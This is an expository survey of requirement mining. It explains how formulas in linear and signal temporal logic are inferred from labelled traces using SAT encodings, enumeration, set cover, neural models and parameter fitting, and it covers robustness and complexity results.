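# Learning formal requirements from data as checkable objectives for learned systems

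## Formal requirements, traces and the mining problem

A formal requirement, or formal specification, is a logical formula that defines which behaviours of a system are acceptable, precisely enough for a computer to check a record of behaviour against it. Engineers have mostly written these formulas by hand. Requirement mining, also called specification mining, infers them from data instead. A program receives recordings of a system at work, often labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and searches for a formula that separates the two groups. People can then read the formula, and software can use it to monitor, train or test the system. Researchers have tried most of the methods on sensor signals, robots and simulated tasks, so any conclusion about AI systems in general is extrapolation.

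The lack of written requirements is especially serious for learned systems, because engineers train them on examples or a numerical score, neither of which states what counts as correct. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) discuss the part of a driverless car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They consider a specification for it hard to write, and for some learned components perhaps impossible. They propose specifying the whole car instead, since "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to write in logic. For the learned part, they would accept a "likely specification" mined from its behaviour.

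The same gap has opened in ordinary software now that AI writes so much of it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of asking a coding tool to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops the repeated number entirely. A short formula can specify which result is intended. Lahiri argues that verification tools have matured over decades but go unused when nobody supplies a formula to check. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe the same bottleneck across software, hardware and physical control systems, where writing specifications by hand is tedious and error-prone.

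### Traces and the logics that describe them

A trace is a record of behaviour over time. It may list which facts are true or false at each time step, or it may be a real-valued signal such as a temperature curve. The smallest statement in a formula is an atomic predicate, such as "the door is open" or "speed is at least 5", which is true or false at each moment.

Propositional logic joins atomic predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The sentence "if the oven door is open, the heating is off" becomes open → ¬heating. This formula is false only at moments when the door is open and the heating is on. It cannot refer to earlier or later moments.

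Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds that. Its formulas are atomic predicates combined with the propositional connectives and two further operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Truth depends on a position i in the trace:

- An atomic predicate p holds at i if p is among the facts recorded at i.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∨ ψ holds if at least one of φ and ψ does.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
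- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, now or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

Most formulas used in practice rely on two abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. "Whenever someone presses the button, the lift eventually comes" is written G(button → F lift).

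Logicians designed LTL for infinite traces, which suit systems with no natural end, such as a lift or an operating system, but recordings are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the finite version, LTLf, which keeps the syntax but changes some truth conditions. X φ is false at the last position, because there is no next one, and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to hold by the end of the trace. For example, "the shop does not ship an order before the customer has paid" is (¬ship) W pay in LTLf, where the "weak until" φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or to the end of the trace if ψ never does. If the customer abandons the order without paying and the shop never ships it, the trace satisfies this formula.

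Moving from infinite to finite traces can greatly change what a formula means. On an infinite trace, G F charged means that a robot's battery is full infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, a formula of this form is equivalent to a statement about the last position only. A mining program that returned G F charged from finite logs would therefore have found only that the good logs end with a full battery. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a formula that requires a to happen, b to follow every a, a to follow every b, and a and b never to happen at the same time. An infinite trace that alternates between a and b satisfies this formula, but no finite trace can.

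They also found an error of this kind in a widely used catalogue of requirements for business processes. Its formula for "a and b are never next to each other", G(a ↔ X ¬b), also forbids a finite trace from ending with a, because any formula starting with X ("next") is false at the last step. The informal descriptions left this out. Using a second kind of "next" that is true at the end of a trace fixes the error. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics in the proof language Lean, distinguishes the two as strong and weak next.

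For signals, Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced the language now known as signal temporal logic (STL). Its atomic predicates compare numbers, as in x ≥ 25, and its temporal operators carry a time interval. There is no "next", because time is continuous. The truth conditions otherwise follow those of LTL: F over an interval requires φ at some moment inside it, G requires φ throughout, and φ U ψ requires ψ at some moment inside it with φ holding until then. (Definitions differ on whether φ must still hold at the instant ψ begins.)

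Take the sentence "within 10 minutes the room reaches 25 degrees and then stays above 22 for an hour", a variant of an example from Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*. With x for the temperature and time in minutes, it becomes

F≤10 (x ≥ 25 ∧ G≤60 (x > 22)).

The requirement "reach 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stay above 22 for an hour" can be written as F≤10 (x ≥ 25 ∧ G≤60 (x > 22)), where x is the temperature and time is in minutes. This formula is true if, at some moment in the next 10 minutes, the temperature is at least 25 and, from that moment, stays above 22 for 60 minutes. Checking it can take 70 minutes of recording. Without the word "then", the hour might also start now, which gives F≤10 (x ≥ 25) ∧ G≤60 (x > 22). A room that starts at 18 degrees, warms to 25 in eight minutes and stays there satisfies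 the first formula but violates the second immediately, because it starts below 22. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses control sentences with this kind of ambiguity and aims for a translation that preserves it instead of silently picking one reading.

Engineering requirements have much the same form. In an example from Maler and Ničković, the absolute value of a signal x in an electronic circuit must always stay below 6, and within 600 time units of a trigger it must drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300.

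### Robustness

A true/false verdict doesn't show how narrowly a signal meets or misses a requirement, which an engineer would want to know. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other only just clears the threshold, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail. They work in metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL, and propose measuring this difference by how much a signal can be disturbed before its verdict changes.

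For STL the measure is called robustness, written ρ(φ, x, t) for a formula φ, a signal x and a time t. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

- For a predicate x ≥ c, robustness is the margin x(t) − c.
- For ¬φ it is −ρ(φ, x, t).
- For φ ∧ ψ it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For F over the interval from a to b, it is the maximum of ρ(φ, x, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b; for G over the same interval, it is the minimum.
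- For φ U ψ, take each t′ in the interval and find the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of ψ at t′, and the lowest robustness of φ between t and t′. The result is the maximum of these over all t′.

Suppose a sensor records the values 1, 3, 2, 5.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of x | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Margin for "x is at least 2" | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Margin for "x is at least 4" | −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

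The robustness of "always x is at least 2" is the minimum of its row, −1. The robustness of "eventually x is at least 4" is the maximum of its row, 1. The robustness of their conjunction is the smaller of the two, −1. "x is at least 2 until x is at least 4" also has robustness −1, because x starts 1 below the required 2 and reaches 4 only later.

A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Logicians call this property soundness. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine the verdict. For example, if the first reading were 2 instead of 1, "always x is at least 2" and "always x is greater than 2" would both have robustness 0, but the first would be true and the second false.

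The size of the robustness value also indicates how much a signal can change and still satisfy the formula. "Eventually x is at least 4" has robustness 1 on the original signal, so any signal that differs from it by less than 1 at every step also satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive calculation never overstates this tolerance, though it may understate it. For example, "x ≥ 2 or not x ≥ 2" is true of every signal, so no disturbance can make it fail, but on a signal that stays at 3 the calculation returns max(1, −1) = 1. Robustness therefore depends on a formula's wording as well as on which traces satisfy it. It also carries the units of the predicates, so a conjunction about temperature and pressure takes the minimum of degrees and pascals unless someone rescales them first.

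### Inferring a requirement from traces

*Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) defines specification mining as inferring likely properties of a system from observing its execution and its environment. The inferred properties are only likely, because a finite set of traces rarely determines a single formula. In the standard version, the data consist of a set P of positive traces and a set N of negative traces. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) states the task as finding a formula that every trace in P satisfies and no trace in N satisfies.

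If the positive traces of x are (1, 3, 2, 5) and (2, 2, 4, 4), and the negative traces are (1, 2, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 1, 2), then "eventually x is at least 4", "eventually x is at least 3.5" and "the last value is at least 4" each separate the positive traces from the negative ones.

Without a further condition the task is trivial. For any positive and negative trace, one can write a formula that points to the first step where they differ. Joining enough of these with "and" and "or" reproduces the labels exactly. Such a formula is a list of the data in logical notation, and Neider and Roy note that it neither generalises nor makes readable sense. They therefore ask for a smallest formula that fits, counting size as the number of distinct subformulas. When labels may be wrong, a perfect fit is no longer the right goal, and the usual substitute is to minimise the share of traces in the wrong class:

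(positive traces that violate φ + negative traces that satisfy φ) ÷ all traces.

Computed on labelled traces held back for testing, this is the misclassification rate by which most studies judge a mined formula.

Methods differ in the labels they need. Ten of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison of LTL methods use both positive and negative traces. Negative traces can be hard to get, since collecting them may mean crashing cars or harming patients. With positive traces alone, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts every trace. One remedy Neider and Roy describe is to consider only formulas up to a fixed size that fit the data, and choose one that has no stricter alternative among them. For STL, the corresponding approach is to make thresholds as strict as the data allow. The two positive traces above have maxima of 5 and 4, so the strictest version of "eventually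 x is at least c" that fits both has c = 4. Other methods cluster unlabeled traces by similarity and learn a formula for each cluster.

Mining methods also differ in how much of the formula the user supplies. In template-based mining, an engineer writes a skeleton such as "*x* reaches *b* within *a* minutes", and the program fits *a* and *b*. Template-free mining learns the structure as well. Of the 15 STL procedures that Bartocci and colleagues review, six fit only the parameters and nine learn the whole formula. A template adds knowledge that the data lack and shrinks the search, but the program cannot find a requirement that doesn't fit the template, however much data it has. Many methods fall between the two. Some LTL tools accept a sketch with question marks in place of missing operators or whole subformulas, and *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* searches over many templates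 within a restricted class of LTL formulas, simplest first.

A passive method learns from a fixed set of traces. An active one can also run the system, or a model of it, to produce new traces that test uncertain candidate formulas. This makes better use of each trace, provided that the system can be run easily and safely. Bartocci and colleagues also distinguish offline mining, which learns the formula once, from online mining, which revises it as new traces arrive.

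The idea of mining requirements from traces comes from software engineering. According to *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026), the Daikon tool pioneered it by inferring invariants, which are conditions that stay true on every observed run of a program, and later tools extracted temporal rules and the correct order of calls to a software library. Control engineers began applying it to signals after STL was introduced. The earliest STL method in the survey by Bartocci and colleagues dates from 2011.

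### Checking a trace and checking a system

A "checkable" requirement can mean two things, and the difference in difficulty between them is enormous.

Checking one trace is the easy task. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that for STL the work grows linearly with the length of the signal, and that computing robustness is no harder than computing a true/false verdict. A program that checks the trace of a system while it runs is called a monitor. It has only the trace so far, so many monitors have a third verdict, "unknown". If a signal is 5 at time 2, "at some point in the first 10 seconds the signal is positive" is already true, but "the signal is positive throughout the first 10 seconds" remains unknown until second 10, unless the signal drops to zero or below before then. Some monitors instead report a range of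 possible robustness values. If the signal stays at 1 for the first five seconds, the final robustness will be at least 1 for the "at some point" formula and at most 1 for the "throughout" formula, whatever comes next.

The hard task is to prove that every trace a system can produce satisfies the formula. According to Seshia and colleagues, this requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property. A verifier then determines whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually returns a counterexample, which is a trace that shows the violation. When the system has finitely many states and the property is in LTL or LTLf, an algorithm can always decide the question. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Formulas are usually short, however, and De Giacomo and Vardi note that the exponential part depends only on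 the formula. For STL the problem is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, so no algorithm can answer every case.

Learned components add to the difficulty because a neural network has very many parameters and changes whenever engineers retrain it. The environment can be hard to model too, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, let alone model all its possible behaviours. For systems with physical parts, Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues report that engineers commonly simulate many scenarios, check each trace and hope that the sample covers the cases that matter. Lahiri describes a similar limit for programs, where tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each execution as it occurs, and only a proof covers all inputs.

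A mined formula initially describes only the recorded traces. Even if it holds on 10,000 of them, the next trace may violate it. A single violating trace refutes the claim that the system always satisfies the formula, but it does not show whether the system or the formula is at fault, because a miner that has seen too few traces can easily return a requirement stricter than anyone intended.

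## Searching for a propositional or LTL formula that fits labelled traces

Given a finite set P of accepted traces and a finite set N of rejected traces, with no trace in both, the basic mining task is to find a smallest formula that is true on every trace in P and false on every trace in N. Neider and Gavran gave what they believe was the first algorithm to solve this for full LTL without a template in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018).

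Without the word "smallest", the task is easy. In the simplest case each trace is a single moment, so propositional logic is enough. Suppose someone has labelled five states of an oven:

| Door open | Heating on | Light on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | accepted |
| no | yes | no | accepted |
| no | no | no | accepted |
| yes | yes | yes | rejected |
| yes | yes | no | rejected |

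One formula that fits simply lists the accepted rows:

(open ∧ ¬heating ∧ light) ∨ (¬open ∧ heating ∧ ¬light) ∨ (¬open ∧ ¬heating ∧ ¬light).

This recipe works for any table in which no row has both labels, so every such table has a fitting formula. But the list also rejects the three possible states missing from the table, such as an oven with its door open, its heating off and a broken bulb. The formula ¬(open ∧ heating) also fits the table, but accepts those three states. It has four distinct subformulas, while the list has 14, and no smaller formula fits the table.

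For longer traces, the formula that joins all the first differences between accepted and rejected traces plays the same role. If φ(α, β) points to the first position where accepted trace α and rejected trace β differ, the combined formula

⋁<sub>α∈P</sub> ⋀<sub>β∈N</sub> φ(α, β)

has 10,000 pieces when there are 100 traces of each label.

Researchers measure formula size in two ways. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, while most later tools count every node of the syntax tree, including repeats. The formula (p U G q) ∨ X G q has size 6 by the first measure and 8 by the second, because G q occurs twice. Sizes reported for different tools are therefore not always comparable.

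### Encoding the search for a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a propositional formula and looks for true/false values of its variables that make the formula true. Modern solvers can handle millions of variables. Neider and Gavran use one to check whether any LTL formula of size n fits the labelled traces, starting at n = 1 and increasing n by one until a formula fits.

They represent the unknown LTL formula as n numbered nodes, one for each distinct subformula. Node n is the whole formula, and the arguments of an operator always have lower numbers than the operator itself. The encoding uses these variables:

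- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which is an operator or an atomic predicate.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right argument of node i.
- y(i, t, τ) is true if the subformula at node i holds at position t of trace τ.

Some constraints make sure that the nodes form a proper formula. Every node has exactly one label, and node 1 is an atomic predicate. Every later node has exactly one left and one right argument among the lower-numbered nodes. (The encoding ignores the arguments a label doesn't need, such as the right argument of "not".)

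Further constraints give each label its meaning at every position of every trace:

- If node i is the atomic predicate p, then y(i, t, τ) is true exactly when trace τ records p at position t.
- If node i is "not" with argument j, then y(i, t, τ) ↔ ¬y(j, t, τ).
- If node i is "or" with arguments j and k, then y(i, t, τ) ↔ y(j, t, τ) ∨ y(k, t, τ).
- If node i is "next" with argument j, then y(i, t, τ) ↔ y(j, t + 1, τ).
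- If node i is "until" with arguments j and k, then y(i, t, τ) is true exactly when y(k, t′, τ) is true for some t′ ≥ t and y(j, t″, τ) is true for every t″ from t up to but not including t′.

The "next" operator needs a special rule at the last position of a trace. Neider and Gavran use infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, so "next" at the loop's last position refers to its first. On finite traces, "next" is false at the last position.

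Finally, y(n, 0, τ) must be true for every accepted trace and false for every rejected one. This ties the formula to the labels.

Suppose there is one predicate p, an accepted trace in which p is false and then true, and a rejected trace in which p is false twice. For n = 1, the only candidate is p, which is false at the start of the accepted trace, so the solver reports that no solution exists. For n = 2, node 1 is p and node 2 is an operator applied to it. ¬p fails because it is true at the start of both traces. X p and F p both work, and the solver may return either. Neider and Gavran set no preference among the smallest formulas, but their program can then list the others.

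The loop must end because the large formula built from pairwise differences always fits, which puts an upper limit on n. Users can also add their own constraints, such as requiring the top node to be "always".

The drawback is the size of the encoding, which grows with the cube of trace length. Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 sets of random traces, each ten positions long, labelled by formulas that engineers commonly use. Each set contained between 50 and 5,000 positions across all its traces. Above about 2,000 positions, the solver often ran out of time.

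The second algorithm runs the SAT search on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With subsets of size three, it finished all 192 sets, in 21 seconds on average. It does not guarantee a smallest formula. About 70% of its formulas were as small as those from the pure SAT search, but overall its formulas were on average 1.41 times larger, and a few were four times larger.

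According to Neider and Roy, most later solver-based tools keep this separation between the shape of the formula and its truth on the traces. These tools change the solver, or prepare the possible shapes in advance so that several computers can share the search.

### Enumeration

Instead of using a solver, one can generate formulas from smallest to largest and test each one. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that, for LTL without negation or "until", an alphabet of s letters gives at most (4s + 20)<sup>k</sup> formulas of size up to k. For three letters, this bound is about 34 million at size 5 and about 10<sup>15</sup> at size 10. Testing one formula takes time proportional to the total length of the traces, so longer traces slow the search far less than larger formulas do.

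To save work, enumeration programs store the truth value of each formula at every position of every trace, then compute the values of a larger formula from those of its parts. The table below shows this for four short traces from an example in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025). A 1 means true.

| Formula | aabaa (accepted) | baaa (accepted) | abab (rejected) | aab (rejected) |
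|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11011 | 0111 | 1010 | 110 |
| X a | 10110 | 1110 | 0100 | 100 |
| F a | 11111 | 1111 | 1110 | 110 |
| G F a | 11111 | 1111 | 0000 | 000 |

A formula fits if its first digit is 1 for both accepted traces and 0 for both rejected ones. Of the four formulas, only G F a fits. On finite traces, it means that the last letter is a.

The formula F G a produces the same row as G F a, so the program can discard F G a. Any larger formula built from one would have the same values as the corresponding formula built from the other. This pruning, called observational equivalence, never loses a smallest solution. It becomes less effective as the traces get longer or more numerous, because two formulas are then less likely to have identical rows.

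Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, moved this search to graphics processors, which carry out many simple operations at once. They store each row of truth values as the bits of an integer, so "next" shifts all the bits one place to the left. For "eventually", the program repeatedly combines the row with a shifted copy of itself, shifting by 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. A trace with 64 positions needs six of these steps. Starting from 00001000, the steps give 00011000, 01111000 and 11111000. The first five bits of the result are 1 because the event happens at the fifth position and is still to come at the first four.

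Memory still runs out, so their program stores a shortened code for each long table of values and discards any formula whose code is already present, even though some of the discarded formulas are new. It also splits large sets of traces, solves the parts and joins the answers. Either shortcut can make the program miss the smallest formula. With them, it handled at least 2,048 times more traces than earlier learners and ran at least 46 times faster on average.

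### Combining small formulas by set cover

Many useful requirements are several short rules joined by "and" or "or". *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarlet, a tool built around this observation. In the paper's example, a robot must visit an office (o) to collect waste and then a container (c) to empty it, without entering a wet area (w). The example has one accepted trace and three rejected ones. In one rejected trace the robot visits the container before the office, and in the other two it crosses the wet area.

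The formula F(o ∧ F X c), "visit the office and later the container", is true on the accepted trace and the two wet traces, and false on the trace with the wrong order. The formula G ¬w, "never enter the wet area", is false on the wet traces but true on the trace with the wrong order. Neither formula fits alone, but their conjunction does.

Scarlet first enumerates what Raha and colleagues call directed formulas, which state that certain facts occur in a fixed order, sometimes with a minimum gap. It also uses their mirror images, such as G ¬w. A second procedure then combines these formulas with "and" and "or" to look for one that separates the traces. They call this problem Boolean set cover, after the classic problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. Scarlet is an "anytime" algorithm, so it can output a fitting formula early and replace it with smaller ones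 as it runs. It cannot learn formulas that contain "until".

Bolt, a tool by Bathie and colleagues, combines full enumeration with set cover. It enumerates all LTLf formulas up to size 8, then combines them using only "and" and "or". These operators never refer to later positions, so from then on only each formula's truth value at the first position of each trace matters. In a sample of 780 tasks, merging formulas that agree on these values cut their number by a factor of 3.5 on average. Bolt also drops many formulas when it has another that is no larger and correctly classifies at least the same traces.

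A combination of formulas from the collection can fit the traces exactly when, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, some formula in the collection is true on the accepted one and false on the rejected one. If this condition holds, Bolt builds larger and larger combinations and keeps the 100 best of each size. If it has found no fitting formula by size 70, it splits the accepted or the rejected traces in half and solves each half. It joins the two answers with "or" if it split the accepted traces and with "and" if it split the rejected ones. This procedure always finds a fitting formula if the collection allows one, but not necessarily the smallest.

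### Current speed and size

The largest comparison comes from Bathie and colleagues, who assembled 15,595 tasks and gave each tool 60 seconds per task on an ordinary processor.

| Task family | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Ordered sequence: a U (b U (c …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subset: F a ∧ F b ∧ F c … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
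| Hamming: one accepted trace, many near-copies rejected | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| Random Boolean combinations | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were no larger than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. Scarlet still did better on the subset family, whose formulas closely match those Scarlet enumerates.

On the 11,038 tasks that both programs could run, the GPU program still solved more than Bolt (10,948 against 10,259), and both took about 2.5 seconds on average. But the GPU version tested could not handle traces of 64 or more positions, which excluded the other 4,557 tasks. It also uses fewer operators, so Bathie and colleagues see little value in comparing formula sizes.

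Bathie and colleagues report that Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas above size 15. Bolt learns much larger formulas, but only by combining formulas of size 8 or less. If a requirement needs temporal operators nested more deeply than these small formulas allow, Bolt can reproduce its labels on the given traces only by combining smaller formulas, and the result may label new traces differently from the requirement.

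These tasks are also much smaller and cleaner than real recordings, with at most 100 traces per label, at most 64 positions per trace, and no labelling errors. Valizadeh and colleagues note that industrial data can contain millions of traces with millions of events each. Solvers and enumeration both remain in use. For example, the program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), which selects new traces to query, can use either.

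### Why the search is hard in theory

Complexity theorists study a yes/no version of the task: given P, N and a number k, does a formula of size at most k fit? This problem is in NP, meaning a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size). For most versions of LTL it is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has ruled it out.

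Mascle and colleagues show the difficulty by translating a known NP-complete problem, hitting set, into formula learning. Hitting set asks for the fewest items that include at least one member of every set on a list. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the answer is two items, for example 2 and 3. To translate this, write one accepted trace per set, with the letter a<sub>i</sub> at position i if the set contains i and the letter b otherwise:

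- {1, 2} becomes a₁ a₂ b b.
- {2, 3} becomes b a₂ a₃ b.
- {3, 4} becomes b b a₃ a₄.

The only rejected trace is b b b b. A smallest fitting formula is F(a₂ ∨ a₃), and its letters solve the original hitting set problem. A fast learner for such formulas would therefore solve every hitting set problem quickly.

This translation needs a new letter for every item, but Mascle and colleagues give other proofs that need only two or three letters. They classify all 32 versions of negation-free LTL built from F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("next"), "and" and "or". With a fixed alphabet, the problem is NP-complete for 19 of them and solvable in polynomial time for the other 13. The easy versions are weak because none of them can combine "next" with "and" or "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or".

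Learning formulas in full LTL, with negation and "until", is hard as well. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves this for infinite traces by reduction from SAT. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) shows that learning is NP-complete for LTL and for two related logics, one for branching futures and one for what groups of agents can achieve, when formulas may contain any number of binary operators. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) summarizes this work and describes the problem as NP-complete for almost all standard fragments.

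So unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a smallest formula in polynomial time on every input. This is a worst-case result, and typical data may be much easier. If the target formula is small, plain enumeration finds it in time that grows only linearly with the number and length of the traces. Most importantly, the hard part is finding a *small* formula, since the list of pairwise differences takes only polynomial time to write down. Scarlet and Bolt exploit this by accepting a formula that is fairly small but not necessarily the smallest.

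Guaranteeing even a fairly small formula can be hard. For formulas that use only "next" and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a formula at most three times the smallest possible size. For formulas that use only "eventually" and "and", with an unlimited alphabet, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size within a factor below about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of traces, unless P = NP. Neither Scarlet nor Bolt guarantees such a bound for full LTL.

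### Wrong labels

The methods so far assume that every label is correct. One mislabelled trace can force an exact learner to add a clause just for that trace, and if the same trace appears with both labels, no formula fits the data.

Solver-based tools deal with this by switching from SAT to MaxSAT, where the solver must satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft ones as it can. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) keeps the constraints on the formula's shape hard, so the result is always a well-formed LTLf formula, and makes agreement with each label a soft constraint. Neider and Roy expect that almost all solver-based learners could do the same if their solver supports soft constraints.

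Minimising errors alone would again produce formulas that merely list the data, because a large enough formula can always reach zero errors on data without contradictions. Raha and colleagues therefore let the user set a threshold ε and search for a smallest formula that misclassifies at most that share of the traces. With 200 traces and ε = 0.05, the formula may misclassify up to ten. Enumeration is easy to adapt, because the program only has to count a formula's errors instead of rejecting it at the first one.

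Choosing the threshold requires care in safety work. If four of the 200 traces show a rare but real failure, a learner with ε = 0.05 may return a formula that misclassifies all four, because it cannot distinguish a rare event from a labelling mistake.

### Neural networks that write the formula directly

A neural network can translate a trace into a formula in one pass, without a search. In *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic*, İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis (2024) trained several such models, some using the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, and others using Mamba, a newer alternative without attention layers. The training data came from an earlier project that had generated random LTL formulas and found a trace satisfying each one. İsık and colleagues reversed these pairs, so that the models take a trace as input and output a formula.

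Unlike Scarlet and Bolt, their models take a single trace as input, with no rejected traces to compare it with. The trace is symbolic, so it may leave some facts open and stand for many concrete traces. Since the formula "true" fits every trace, the researchers also measure how specific each formula is to its trace. They report that the models produce correct and distinctive formulas with a fraction of the computation that combinatorial search needs.

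The models write formulas with the operator first, so a U b becomes U a b. In this notation, a formula is malformed only if it stops before an operator has all its arguments or continues after the formula is complete. İsık and colleagues prevent both errors by controlling when the model may emit its end marker.

This guarantees correct grammar, but not that the formula is true of the trace or small. The exact SAT learners are sound (their output always fits the data), complete (they find a fitting formula whenever one exists) and minimal. In Neider and Roy's comparison, Scarlet and the GPU program keep only soundness, and two methods based on graph neural networks have none of the three properties. A program can restore soundness by checking the formula against the trace afterwards and discarding it if it is false. İsık and colleagues do this in their evaluation, with a limit of 30 seconds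 per formula. But the user gets no formula if the check fails, and a formula that passes may not be the smallest.

*End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding* (Wan et al., 2024) trains a new neural network on each set of labelled traces. The network's learned parameters correspond one-to-one to an LTLf formula, so the formula expresses exactly what the network computes. The paper reports accuracy up to 7% better than earlier methods.

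Direct translation also handles names poorly. Renaming the atomic predicates in a trace should change only the names in the formula, but a model with a fixed vocabulary has no representation for a predicate it never saw in training. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, built a Transformer that processes one copy of the input for each predicate, with the same parameters for every copy. They prove that renaming the predicates in the input renames them in the output and changes nothing else. The model can also take on new predicates after training. It outperformed GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, at writing a trace that satisfies a given formula. Işık and Li did not test it on the reverse task, finding a formula that fits given traces.

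## Learning STL formulas: thresholds, time bounds and structure

There are finitely many LTL formulas of any given size, so a program can in principle try them all. STL formulas also contain real numbers, so even "x reaches c within a minutes" covers infinitely many requirements, one for each choice of c and a. Most STL learners therefore treat the formula's structure and its numbers as two separate problems. Fitting the numbers is easier, and researchers worked on it first.

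### Fitting the numbers in a template

*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced parametric STL, a notation for formula templates with unspecified thresholds and time bounds. A template's validity domain for a given trace is the set of values that make the formula true on that trace.

The template F≤a (x ≥ 25) means that the room reaches 25 degrees within *a* minutes. If a recording shows the room first reaching 25 degrees after 8 minutes, the formula is true for every a ≥ 8, even a = 500. Positive traces alone cannot rule out such loose bounds, so Asarin and colleagues look for the tightest value, which here is a = 8.

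Raising a can only make this formula easier to satisfy. Many parameters are monotone in this way. Raising p makes "x < p" easier to satisfy and "x > p" harder. A later deadline makes "eventually" easier, and a longer duration makes "always" harder.

Monotonicity allows a program to find the tightest value by bisection. It starts with one value that fails and one that works, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that still contains the boundary. Starting from 0 and 20 minutes, the search for a runs as follows:

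| Value tested | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | true | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | false | 5 to 10 |
| 7.5 | false | 7.5 to 10 |
| 8.75 | true | 7.5 to 8.75 |
| 8.125 | true | 7.5 to 8.125 |

Bisection narrows the range to less than 0.01 minutes in eleven tests, while trying every multiple of 0.01 would take about 2,000. For such a simple template, a program could also read the answer directly from the recording. But bisection works for any monotone template, however deeply nested, and needs only a monitor that returns true or false.

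A template with several parameters may have no single tightest formula. Suppose the template is F≤a (x ≥ 25 ∧ G≤b (x > 22)), meaning "reach 25 degrees within a minutes and then stay above 22 for b minutes". The room reaches 25 at minute 8 and cools to 22 at minute 30. It is back at 25 at minute 40 and stays there until the recording ends at minute 120. The largest possible b is just under 22 if a = 8, and 80 if a = 40. Neither formula implies the other, so someone has to decide whether speed or duration matters more.

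Asarin and colleagues approximate the whole boundary of such trade-offs. Testing one combination of parameter values also shows that every looser combination works if it works, or that every tighter one fails if it fails. Each test takes little computation, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

They also tried computing the validity domain exactly, as a set of linear inequalities. For a three-parameter template describing a signal that settles after a disturbance, this took 3 seconds on 8 samples and 84 seconds on 16, and did not finish within 10 minutes on 32. The approximate search handled all 1,024 samples of the same signal. A later paper, *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL*, computes the valid parameters recursively from the parts of the formula, much as a monitor computes robustness.

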